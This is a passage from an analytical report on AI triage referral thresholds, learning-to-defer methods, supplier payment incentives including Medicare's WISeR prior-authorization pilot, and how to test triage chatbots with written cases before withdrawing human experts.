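(The opening example of a cut to 1,000 referrals assumed a different spread of probabilities, so its figures do not continue this table.)

The target saves 300 reviews, which would have cost 600, but adds 15 misses, which do 3,000 of harm. It is worthwhile only if the experts' other work is worth at least 10 for each review given up. A hospital might be able to name such work if, for instance, the same doctors also staff an emergency department. A buyer who cannot name any is acting as if a miss mattered less than the stated 200. If a review is worth only the 2 that it costs, a threshold of 6% makes sense when L, the harm of a miss, is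 2/0.06, or about 33, which is one-sixth of what the buyer stated.

An auditor can do this calculation with only the threshold and the cost of a review, then ask the buyer to defend the result. The auditor should also ask about staffing, because a buyer who sets no target but leaves posts vacant also raises k. A target of 1,500 would add no misses in this example, since the experts could not have reviewed more cases. Because the rule only balances costs, it does not limit the miss rate, so a buyer who wants a limit has to add one.

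Doctors also apply a stricter threshold when capacity is short. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* compared four intensive care units that usually had beds with six that often did not. Over 90 days, the units with beds admitted 80.1% of candidates and the others 61.6%. Part of the gap is built in, because the researchers grouped the units by how often they refused patients for lack of a bed. But doctors in the units short of beds also judged more candidates too sick to benefit (9.0% against 6.3%). Their patients may have been sicker, but if they were not, some of the refusals on medical grounds were really due to the lack of beds.

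To avoid the same confusion, triage software that takes capacity into account should estimate p from the request alone and let capacity affect only k. Anyone who reviews a closed request can then see whether the system closed it because the person seemed well or because expert time was short.

### When a longer queue does harm

One objection to referring more cases is that urgent requests may wait behind minor ones. If a nurse reviews six requests an hour in order of arrival and 12 are waiting, a new caller with chest pain waits two hours. With a higher referral threshold that kept the queue to six, the caller would wait one hour.

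However, if the nurse takes the most urgent request first, the caller waits only until the current review ends, about ten minutes at most, whichever threshold the service uses. Ranking the queue helps this caller more than raising the threshold does, and it turns nobody away. It also needs no better software, because a system should close the six safest requests only if it can identify them, and in that case it can put them at the back of the queue instead.

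A ranking can go out of date. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that a harmful post does more damage the more people view it while it waits for review, and nobody can fully predict how many will. The platform learns more as the views come in, so it should keep re-ranking the queue. Patients can also get worse while they wait, so a triage service needs a way for them to report it.

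Even in a well-ranked queue, each new referral makes the people at the back wait longer. Saketos and colleagues include a formula for the resulting harm. It divides time into short periods. In each period, every waiting request adds harm h, and the expert has a probability μ of finishing a review. The total harm from clearing a queue of b requests is h × b(b + 1)/(2μ) on average. One more request therefore adds h × (b + 1)/μ, which replaces k in the rule. The table uses h = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, with L and c as before.

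| Requests already waiting | Cost of adding one more | Referral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% |
| 9 | 4 | 3% |
| 19 | 8 | 5% |

A request with a 2.5% chance of needing an expert is worth referring when four others are waiting but not when nine are. These figures assume that no new requests arrive. If requests keep arriving, an extra referral delays them too, so it does more harm than the figures imply.

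The queue argument therefore justifies a higher threshold when a service already ranks its requests and one more referral would still do more harm through delay than the review would prevent. It also applies when requests arrive faster than the experts can ever clear them. The lowest-ranked requests will then expire unread, as users' reports did at Meta, so it is better to close them at once, with advice on what to do if things get worse. But the argument does not justify a target that leaves experts idle, and it supports a higher threshold only while the queue is long, because a threshold fixed for the busiest hour of the week would cause unnecessary misses the rest of the time.

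### Whether tired experts miss more

Another argument for referring less is that overworked experts make mistakes, which the rule so far leaves out. If experts recognise only a share s of the people who need them, a review prevents harm of p × s × L, and the threshold becomes (c + k)/(s × L). The nurses in north-west England had a sensitivity of about 80%, so s is about 0.8. When expert time is not scarce, this raises the threshold only from 1% to 1.25%.

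Fatigue matters more if each extra referral makes experts worse at judging all the others. Suppose the service in the example refers 100 more requests with a p of 3%. The experts see three more people who need them. But if the extra work makes them overlook 2% of the 160 they would otherwise have recognised, they miss about three people, which cancels the gain. Since a very small fatigue effect is enough to do this, it matters whether one exists.

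*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when the usual number was 50. The evidence from telephone triage is less clear. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) examined about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's medical helpline. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see someone the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, but did not change significantly with time since the start of the shift. If fatigue caused this rise, it made nurses more cautious, which would produce needless referrals rather than misses.

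Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a stricter test with data from Sweden's equivalent helpline. They fixed their methods before seeing the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. In the early afternoon, calls went more or less at random to nurses near the end of the morning shift, who had worked 6.5 hours on average, and to nurses who had started about half an hour earlier. The two groups rated urgency almost identically. Ratings before and after breaks did not differ in the expected way either. Overall, nurses gave more high ratings later in the day, but different patients ring at different hours, so an earlier kind of study might have mistaken this pattern for fatigue.

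Neither study checked whether the nurses' decisions were right. Tired nurses could give as many urgent ratings as fresh ones but give more of them to the wrong people. Sexton and colleagues did find more possible under-triage after midnight, though fatigue is only one explanation. A buyer who wants to cut referrals because staff are tired should show from the service's own records that staff miss more cases as their workload grows. Even then, more frequent breaks might solve the problem without cutting referrals.

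### Training a system to choose who decides

The rule so far assumes that someone first builds a model and then chooses a threshold. In *learning to defer*, developers instead train the system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. A classifier makes predictions, and a gate decides who handles each case. During training, the system is penalised for the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it passes on. It can therefore learn where the person is more likely to be right, whereas an ordinary threshold reflects only how uncertain the model is.

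In its basic form, this training has two weaknesses for a service that closes requests. It weights every error equally, so a missed heart attack is penalized no more than a needless appointment unless the developers include L and c in the penalty. It also doesn't account for people being unavailable or performing worse at some hours. Several recent methods try to correct the second weakness.

The method of Wu and colleagues gives each person or model a fixed share of the cases. It tracks how far each one is over its share, and the further over it is, the less likely it is to get the next case. In tests on images, text and bank records, this produced fewer errors than assigning cases at random in the same proportions. Only one of the tests described in detail involved a person, who labelled noisy photographs alongside an image classifier. The method assumes that the right answer becomes known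 straight after each decision, which is rarely true when a service closes a request. It also takes the shares as given, so if a load target sets a share too low, the method will assign cases as well as it can within that limit but won't correct it.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that when posts queue for review, platforms should not send one to reviewers just because software gives it a middling score. Suppose one kind of post is always slightly harmful, while another is harmless half the time and dangerous the other half. Both can have the same average score, but a reviewer adds much more by checking the second.

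Their method estimates how much harm the software's likely mistakes about a post would do while people continue to see it. It sends the post to reviewers if that harm outweighs the delay, which it judges by how many similar posts are already waiting. One version also reserves a place in the queue for a post the software would learn from, since it learns only from posts that reviewers see. In simulations, the method did much better than rules that ignored the queue. It assumes that reviewers always recognise a harmful post, which was clearly not true of Meta's reviewers.

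Saketos and colleagues designed a similar method for language models that can refer questions to an expert. They proved that the best policy refers a question when the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the burden of the review plus the congestion it will add, so the threshold for referral rises as the queue grows. The method learns from completed reviews how far to trust the model's confidence scores. On the medical exam questions, a version that used the scores without adjusting them had 20 to 65 times as much excess loss, compared with the best possible policy, as the most successful version that learned.

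That work assumes that experts are always right and that the costs are known. The costs in its main tests would also not suit triage, because a wrong answer cost only four times as much as a review. Even with nobody waiting, the best policy would refer a case only if the model's chance of being wrong was above about 31%. With L at 200 and c at 2, that threshold is about 1%.

Zhang and colleagues' system accounts for fatigue by tracking how many cases a person has handled and saving that person for cases where help matters most. It keeps the person's workload between a minimum and a maximum, so it penalises passing on too few cases as well as too many. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods when each method handled the same share of cases without help. But the people in these tests were simulated, and their accuracy rose briefly, then fell with each further case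 and never recovered during a session. The tests show that a system can adapt to this kind of fatigue, but they don't show whether nurses or moderators tire this way.

A method advertised as saving experts' time may save it only during development. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual queries to experts. Their method reduces the expert time needed to train the system but doesn't limit how many cases the system refers once in use.

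### How the choice of costs changes the best model

Buyers who compare existing products also have to choose values for L and c, and the choice can determine which product ranks first. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three language models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on records from Nigerian primary health centres. For each patient, the model had to choose between treatment at the centre, same-day referral to hospital and immediate referral.

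| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred immediately (of 100) | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| Same-day patients kept at the centre (of 60) | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Patients referred who could have stayed (of 40) | 19 | 9 | 2 |

Llama 3.1 8B referred the other 77 emergencies for the same day. This is under-triage rather than a miss, but Gabriel and Olawuyi warn that such a delay is likely to be fatal in meningitis or severe sepsis. All three models scored 100% on an older safety measure, which required only that no emergency stayed at the centre.

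Gabriel and Olawuyi then scored the models under three sets of penalties. The emergency-care setting had a penalty of 50 for keeping an emergency at the centre and a small one for a needless referral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average penalty of the three models, at 0.91 per patient. The setting for hospitals near capacity had a penalty of 8 for immediately referring a patient who could have stayed, and smaller penalties for errors on emergencies. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average there, at 1.31, despite delaying 77 emergencies.

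That result depends on a very low penalty for delay. A simple rule that refers every patient the same day delays all 100 emergencies, yet it scored 1.33 in the strained setting. Even if all of that score came from the emergencies, the penalty for each delay would have been less than 2.7. A delayed emergency therefore counted for at most about a third as much as a needless immediate referral. Few doctors would agree to that weighting if asked directly, but a hospital could adopt it without noticing by choosing the top-ranked model.

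In a third, balanced setting, Gabriel and Olawuyi rank Llama 3.3 70B first at 1.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second at 1.91. Their published costs and error counts instead give about 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama and 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude, which reverses the order. They describe their costs as illustrative, and half of the invented patients were emergencies, far more than most clinics see. A buyer would therefore need to use its own costs and mix of patients.

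The benchmark's simple rules are a useful check on whether the costs make sense. In the emergency setting, referring everyone immediately scored 0.70 and beat all three models. In the strained setting, referring everyone the same day came within 0.02 of the top score. If a rule that ignores the patient does as well as the software, either the buyer has chosen the wrong costs or the service does not need the software.

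## Writing the target and the payment terms

A buyer can work out the best referral threshold and still not get it, because the supplier configures the software and responds to what the contract pays for. Buyers are likely to pay for closed requests and money saved because these are easy to count. A contract may leave out the cases that the system should have referred but didn't, which are harder to count.

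### Why a measured goal crowds out an unmeasured one

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, someone does several tasks for a buyer who can measure only some of them. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary may prepare pupils for tests and also teach them to think for themselves. A bonus for test results gives the teacher a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on teaching pupils to think.

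The supplier of a triage system has a similar choice. Its staff can work on reducing referrals, which the buyer measures, or on avoiding misses, which the buyer does not. Let B₁ be the value to the buyer of an extra hour spent on reducing referrals, and B₂ the value of an extra hour spent on avoiding misses. Let s be the time that each extra hour on referrals takes away from avoiding misses. The best bonus for an hour's worth of measured improvement is then

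b = (B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × g).

In the formula's denominator, r is the supplier's dislike of risk, σ² is the random variation in the measured result, and g is how quickly extra effort becomes costly. A noisy measure justifies a smaller bonus because it makes the supplier's income depend on luck.

The numerator matters more here. Suppose B₁ is 60, B₂ is 100, and each extra hour spent on reducing referrals takes half an hour from avoiding misses. The net gain is 60 − 50 = 10, so even a supplier that does not mind risk should get a bonus of 10 instead of 60. If each extra hour takes 0.7 hours from avoiding misses, the net gain is 60 − 70 = −10, and the buyer should offer no bonus for reducing referrals even though it wants fewer of them. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the buyer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

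A supplier can also reduce referrals with almost no effort by raising the referral threshold. The saved time appears in the buyer's next monthly figures. The buyer may discover a missed case weeks later, when the patient reaches hospital, or never, if the patient recovers or goes elsewhere.

Suppose the contract pays v for each closed request and charges f for each miss that comes to light, which happens to a share d of all misses. Closing a request with a probability of need p earns v and costs p × d × f on average. The supplier therefore does best by referring a request only when

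p > v / (d × f).

If v were 8, f were 200 and every miss were discovered, the supplier would choose a threshold of 4%, the best one for the service in the previous section. If only one miss in ten were discovered, the supplier would choose 40%. The buyer could restore the 4% threshold by raising f to 2,000, but only if it knew what share of misses it was discovering.

### Calls that a bot ends

One load target of this kind counts a call as "handled" whenever it ends without the bot passing the caller to anyone. Suppose a helpline's bot takes 10,000 calls and 6,000 of them end this way. The helpline reports that the bot handled 60% of calls, but only 3,600 callers, or 36% of the total, got what they needed. Another 1,400 hung up in frustration and 1,000 had to ring again. If the supplier earns a fee for each handled call, it earns as much from a caller who gives up as from one who gets an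 answer, and it can earn three fees from someone who has to ring three times.

Abandoned and repeated calls may include many of the urgent ones. During the pandemic, NHS 111 was more likely to underestimate a seriously ill caller's condition if they had rung repeatedly. In 2022, millions of NHS 111 callers hung up before anyone answered. If a bot had answered them and they had given up just as quickly, the service could have reported all their calls as handled.

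A stricter measure would count a call as settled only if the caller did not contact the service again within seven days. The supplier could still improve its score by making the bot harder to reach, and a caller who went straight to hospital would count as settled. The buyer can at least count hang-ups separately and pay nothing for them.

### How Medicare pays for denials

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot pays its contractors for denials. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched it in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The services include spinal steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.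 In each state, a technology company uses AI to help review doctors' requests. The software can approve a request, but a clinician must review every denial.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how the company earns its fee:

1. A doctor requests authorization, and the contractor refuses because the request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules.
2. CMS checks that the refusal qualifies for payment. Nobody must have overturned it on resubmission or appeal, and the contractor must have submitted its data and met performance standards.
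3. CMS takes the average amount that Medicare spends on an encounter involving that service in that region, based on historical or comparison prices.
4. CMS applies a discount and then the contractor's payment rate, which is a percentage.
5. CMS adjusts the result for the contractor's quality score, which depends on how accurate and prompt its decisions are.

If a doctor skips the request and treats the patient first, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. If the contractor finds that the claim does not meet the rules, CMS calculates the fee from the amount Medicare would have paid, using the same discount, rate and quality adjustment.

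Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group suing CMS for records of the pilot, puts the contractors' share at up to 20% of the savings. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that implanting an electrical nerve stimulator cost Medicare $17,200 on average in 2024. At 20%, before the discount, denying one such procedure would earn the contractor $3,440.

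The contractor earns nothing from an approval. It also bears the cost of every review, including its clinicians' time, so it has a reason to deny requests and to do so quickly.

### Which wrong denials go unpunished

A denial is wrong if the request met Medicare's coverage rules, and a wrong denial may be a miss. CMS has four main safeguards against wrong denials, but each can fail to catch some of them.

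Clinician review should catch obvious software errors, but the clinicians work for the contractor and may accept what the software suggests. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness. The contractor still refused the operation, citing numbness. Doctors suspect that AI garbles records this way, but nobody has shown whether software or a person made this mistake.

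Some requests also end without anyone considering the patient's need. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) allows contractors to dismiss a request that has missing or invalid details, such as the patient's Medicare number. The doctor then has to submit a new request. A dismissal earns no fee under the published terms, but it saves the contractor the cost of a clinician's review. Contractors can also refuse requests because of technical errors, and a clinician who confirms that the paperwork is inadequate has not established that the patient can do without the treatment.

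Audits can find wrong denials that nobody contested, but they usually have little effect on a contractor's income. EFF found in CMS's records that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. A contractor could make up for a 10% cut by increasing its paid denials by just over 11%. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot, which would be a much stronger deterrent if contractors thought it likely.

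Under the rule of one payment per patient and service, a contractor can't earn a new fee each time it refuses the same request. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the contractor pays for each review. Whether this deters wrong denials depends on how many doctors resubmit. Suppose the fee is $300, each review by a clinician costs $50 and an approval by software costs nothing. If half of doctors give up after a wrong denial and the rest win on resubmission, the contractor earns an average of $150 per wrong denial and spends $75 on reviews. Wrong denials remain profitable unless more than 71% of doctors resubmit. With the $3,440 fee for a stimulator, that threshold rises to about 97%, so the safeguard is weakest for the most expensive services.

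The payment rule also does little to discourage delay. A contractor loses its fee if the doctor resubmits and wins approval within 120 days, according to Mondaq's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs*. The contractor could therefore keep the fee for a patient approved after five months, even though Medicare would have saved nothing.

The last safeguard is that a contractor loses its fee if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. But this leaves the contractor no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of the review. In the formula above, f equals v, so the threshold is 1/d, which is never below 100%. A contractor that ignored review costs and its reputation would gain from denying every request. If appeals reversed one wrong denial in five, the repayment would have to be five times the fee before the contractor stopped profiting from denials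 it knew to be wrong.

Appealing is also difficult. The guide tells contractors to explain in their refusal letters that a doctor who doesn't want to resubmit can treat the patient anyway and submit the claim. Medicare will deny the claim, and the doctor can then appeal. But some doctors won't risk working unpaid, and a patient who never gets the treatment has no denied claim to appeal.

CMS also plans to track hospitalisations, deaths and other outcomes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off*. These figures could reveal serious harm, but most of the affected patients have pain, and someone who spends six months in pain because a contractor wrongly refused an injection may not appear in them.

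### The first six months

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in JAMA in October 2026. They compared how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted services in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the main results, and Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) gives the unadjusted changes.

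| | Spinal steroid injections | Other targeted services | Services planned for the pilot but never brought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted change, pilot states | −7% | −22% | −2% |
| Unadjusted change, other states | +14% | −4% | +5% |
| Estimated effect of the pilot | −15% | about −20% | no significant change |
| Estimated effect, January to March | −21% | −21% | |
| Estimated effect, April to June | −9% | −18% | |

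The last column is a check on whether the pilot states were already changing in some other way. It covers services that CMS had planned to include but left out. Their use did not change significantly, which is good evidence that the pilot caused most of the fall in the included services. The check is not perfect, because the unadjusted figures for the omitted services also moved about 7% further down in the pilot states than elsewhere. That could be chance, but if it was not, something besides the pilot may have contributed to the fall in injections, especially the smaller fall in the second quarter.

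Patients may also have crossed state lines. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who gets regular injections for back pain, told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for future treatment. If many patients did this, treatment would fall in the pilot states and rise in the comparison states without anyone losing care.

The effect on injections more than halved between the first and second quarters. Doctors may have learned what paperwork the contractors wanted, or the contractors may have fixed their systems. Some patients may have had an injection in May that they should have had in February, which would make the second quarter look better than it was. Barnett warned that the extra work might bring little change in who gets care (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026).

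Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether a 15% fall in injections eliminated only useless ones or also many that would have helped. To find out, clinicians would have to examine the records of patients who did not get treatment, including those whose doctors never requested it.

Records that EFF obtained show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. These figures don't show how many patients lost treatment, because a doctor could resubmit a refused request and get it approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for the pilot, said he expected results to differ at first from those in Medicare Advantage, and that CMS expected approvals to rise as doctors got used to the requirements.

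Delays were also common. CMS expects a decision within three days, but one request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey, sixteen Washington State hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to be approved (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*).

In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, released another 800 pages of records. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March, which Hanson describes:

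| Contractor | What CMS raised | The contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it met deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
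| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline | None in the released records |

The letters show that CMS noticed problems within weeks and was willing to threaten Innovaccer's payments, but not how many patients went without treatment they needed.

### Payment terms or a rushed launch

Many of the early problems had little to do with how CMS paid the contractors. CMS named the contractors on 6 November 2025, less than two months before the pilot began, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. It updated their guide on 23 December to reflect a change in the payment terms. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS refused to delay, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Approvals earn nothing, so the fee does not explain Innovaccer's decision.

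Contractors do not earn a fee for a backlog either. RISE's *New report* describes contractors issuing tracking numbers that Medicare's payment systems rejected, and others that arrived days late and left claims unpaid. The payment terms may have worsened the delays by giving contractors a reason to employ few clinicians, but a company with enough staff would still have needed working software.

The fall in injections in the JAMA study shrank while the fee for a denial stayed in place, which is also consistent with a difficult launch. The remaining fall could be the effect of prior authorization under any payment terms. *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims*, a 2026 article by health economists in The Conversation, notes that patients generally get fewer services when insurers require prior authorization. Contractors in every pilot state earned money from denials, so the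 study cannot separate the effect of the fee from the effect of requiring prior authorization.

The payment terms are a more plausible cause of the denials, but the evidence is circumstantial. Virtix may have refused so many requests because it earned money by refusing them, because doctors sent incomplete records, or because many of the treatments were unnecessary. CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of denials, but the letters do not establish the cause.

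CMS could test this with its own records. Hanson reports that Medicare already required prior authorization for implanted spinal stimulators in hospital outpatient departments, and that it pays its regional contractors the cost of their reviews instead of a share of savings. CMS could give both groups of contractors the same stimulator requests and compare their decisions. If the WISeR contractors denied more requests, and independent clinicians judged the extra denials wrong, the savings-based fee would be a likely cause. The comparison would be more convincing if CMS also moved some randomly chosen WISeR contractors to a fixed fee.

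### The case for the pilot

Medicare has a problem with unnecessary treatment. Its spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and investigators found several cases of fraud. When a contractor steers a patient away from a useless operation, the patient also avoids its risks. Prior authorization is one of the few ways an insurer can prevent waste before it pays. The pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers.

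The health economists in The Conversation also see an advantage in the payment terms. CMS pays contractors a fixed percentage of the savings, so its payments cannot exceed what Medicare saves on the denied treatments. A WISeR contractor also gains less from each denial than a Medicare Advantage insurer does, because it gets at most a fifth of the savings, while the insurer keeps all of them.

Most of the savings on skin substitutes, however, will come from a price cut. In January 2026 Medicare reduced what it pays from an average of $1,470 per square centimetre to about $127, and CMS expects this alone to cut national spending on them by nearly 90%. An evaluation that credited the pilot with this reduction would greatly exaggerate its benefit. If CMS calculated the fee from the old average price, a 20% share would be $294 per square centimetre, more than twice what the treatment now costs.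 CMS has the option of using comparison prices, which could prevent this.

Software can also speed up approval. Jeremy Friese, who runs the Oklahoma contractor Humata Health, told KFF Health News that 88% of requests with adequate clinical support get an "immediate yes". If that is accurate, most qualifying patients in the state wait very little, although the other 12% may include those with the most complicated cases.

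The case becomes weaker if CMS adds services that patients usually need. Suppose a contractor wrongly denies 10% of the requests that meet the rules. If half of all requests meet them, it makes 5 wrong denials per 100 requests. If 95% do, it makes 9.5, and there is much less waste to find. EFF's records include a June 2025 planning document that names cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions. Sutton told KFF Health News that CMS was not currently considering any changes to the list.

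Congress may end the pilot first. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill that would bar federal money for the pilot.

### Other ways to pay a supplier

A buyer has several alternatives to paying for closed requests or denials. The table applies four contracts to the previous section's triage service and its 10,000 requests. As before, each review takes expert time worth 8, and each miss does 200 in harm. The lower half shows what the supplier earns, in the same unit, if the buyer discovers every miss.

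| | Threshold 1% | Threshold 4% | Threshold 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Misses | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| Paid 1 per closed request | 7,500 | 8,500 | 8,800 |
| Fixed fee | 8,500 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Fee of 28,500, less 8 per referral and 200 per miss | 4,500 | 8,500 | 7,900 |
| Fixed fee, paid only if the miss rate is at most 20% | 8,500 | 8,500 | 0 |

Payment per closed request leads the supplier to choose the highest referral threshold. A fixed fee removes that reward, but the supplier still has a reason to keep its own costs low. If it employs the experts, every referral costs it money, so the contract has an unwritten load target. If the buyer employs them, the supplier can refer too many requests to protect its reputation. But the supplier may also expect the buyer to renew the contract only if referrals fall.

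A fixed fee would have a different effect in WISeR, where only denials require a clinician. Contractors would spend least by letting software approve nearly everything. Few patients would lose care, but Medicare would save little. Reimbursing contractors for their review costs, as Medicare does with its regional contractors, removes that incentive but gives them no reason to work efficiently.

A contract that ties pay to audited accuracy in both directions charges the supplier for misses and for needless use of experts. It is the only contract in the table that makes the 4% threshold the most profitable one for the supplier. The charge for each error must reflect the harm that error does. In WISeR, an auditor would check approvals as well as denials, and the supplier would be charged for mistakes of either kind.

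This contract depends on finding the misses. If the buyer found only one in ten and still charged 200 for each one found, the supplier would earn more at the 6% threshold (17,800) than at 4% (15,700). The supplier could also influence the audit by recording closed requests as abandoned or dismissed, so that auditors never see them, or by arguing for a narrow definition of need. The buyer should therefore choose the auditors and draw the sample from all requests that ended without an expert, however the supplier recorded them.

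A cap on the miss rate is easier to explain to patients and gives the buyer a clear reason to withhold payment. But a cap alone lets the supplier meet it by referring everyone, so the contract also needs a limit on referrals or a charge for them. A supplier well below the cap has no reason to improve and may let its miss rate rise to the cap. A supplier can also meet an average cap by doing well on common conditions while missing most cases of a rare one, or by doing well in English and badly in other languages. Separate caps for the most dangerous conditions and for different groups of patients would help, but there would be fewer misses to measure in each group.

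Chance makes any cap harder to enforce. At the 4% threshold, the service closes 8,500 requests, and 40 of them are misses. If the buyer had experts check 170 of those requests at random, they would have a 45% chance of finding no misses, even though the system was missing one in five people who needed an expert.

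## Testing the system before experts are withdrawn

A buyer can penalise a supplier under a contract only for the misses that somebody finds. Misses are easiest to find before launch, when experts still handle every request and the buyer can compare each decision the system would have made with an expert's.

The buyer should begin with the cheapest and safest tests:

1. Written cases show whether the system recognises need when it has all the facts.
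2. Simulated conversations show whether it can get those facts from a patient, and whether it keeps to a correct decision when the patient objects.
3. In silent running, the system makes a decision on every real request, but experts handle all the requests as usual and do not see what it decided.
4. In a trial, the system closes real requests for one group of people and not for another, and researchers compare what happens to both groups.

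A system that fails one test should not go on to the next. The buyer needs to test the version, instructions and referral threshold it intends to use, because changing any of them can change the results.

### Written cases

Most published tests of language models use written cases. The best known is a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.

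The tool gave too low a rating in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), and too high a rating in 65% of responses to cases that patients could safely have monitored at home. It might therefore send too many patients to a GP practice and too few to a hospital.

The 64 responses came from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health's responses often identified the warning signs but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. When the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six illnesses, the error rate is 17%. The researchers ran the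 added tests more than two weeks after the original ones, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

The reviewers also criticised the prompts and the answer format. The messages set out symptoms and medical history under headings, and half of them included findings such as laboratory results. ChatGPT Health was instructed to use only the information given and to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. One reviewer did not think real patients would write this way and suggested letting the model answer freely. Another pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. A third objection was that the 16 versions barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests.

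Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes answers easier to compare. They also argued that real messages are less complete, so performance with real patients was unlikely to be better. They had not tested any other wording.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues did test other wordings in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They could not access ChatGPT Health, so they gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models. The table shows the results for the four descriptions of clear emergencies.

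| Message | Answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter | 21% |

The 50% figure is misleading. In all of those answers the model had recommended care the same day, but the scale has no option between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders recorded the less urgent one. Many free-text answers also sensibly told the patient to go to hospital if certain signs were present, which a single-letter answer cannot express.

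Making a model answer by picking a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. A buyer should therefore run written cases in the format patients will use, and grade the answers by what a patient would do after reading them.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found far fewer missed emergencies in a test of psychiatric cases, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They wrote 112 cases with the help of a language model and gave each one to 15 chatbots in a single, complete message. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. In 763 of their 786 errors across all levels of urgency, they recommended more urgent care than the case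 needed.

The 5.5% has a wide margin of error, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because every chatbot saw the same 28 emergencies. The reasoning behind the misses resembles the reasoning behind the asthma errors. The chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly but chose a lower rating because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. Written cases should therefore include emergencies that lack the classic sign.

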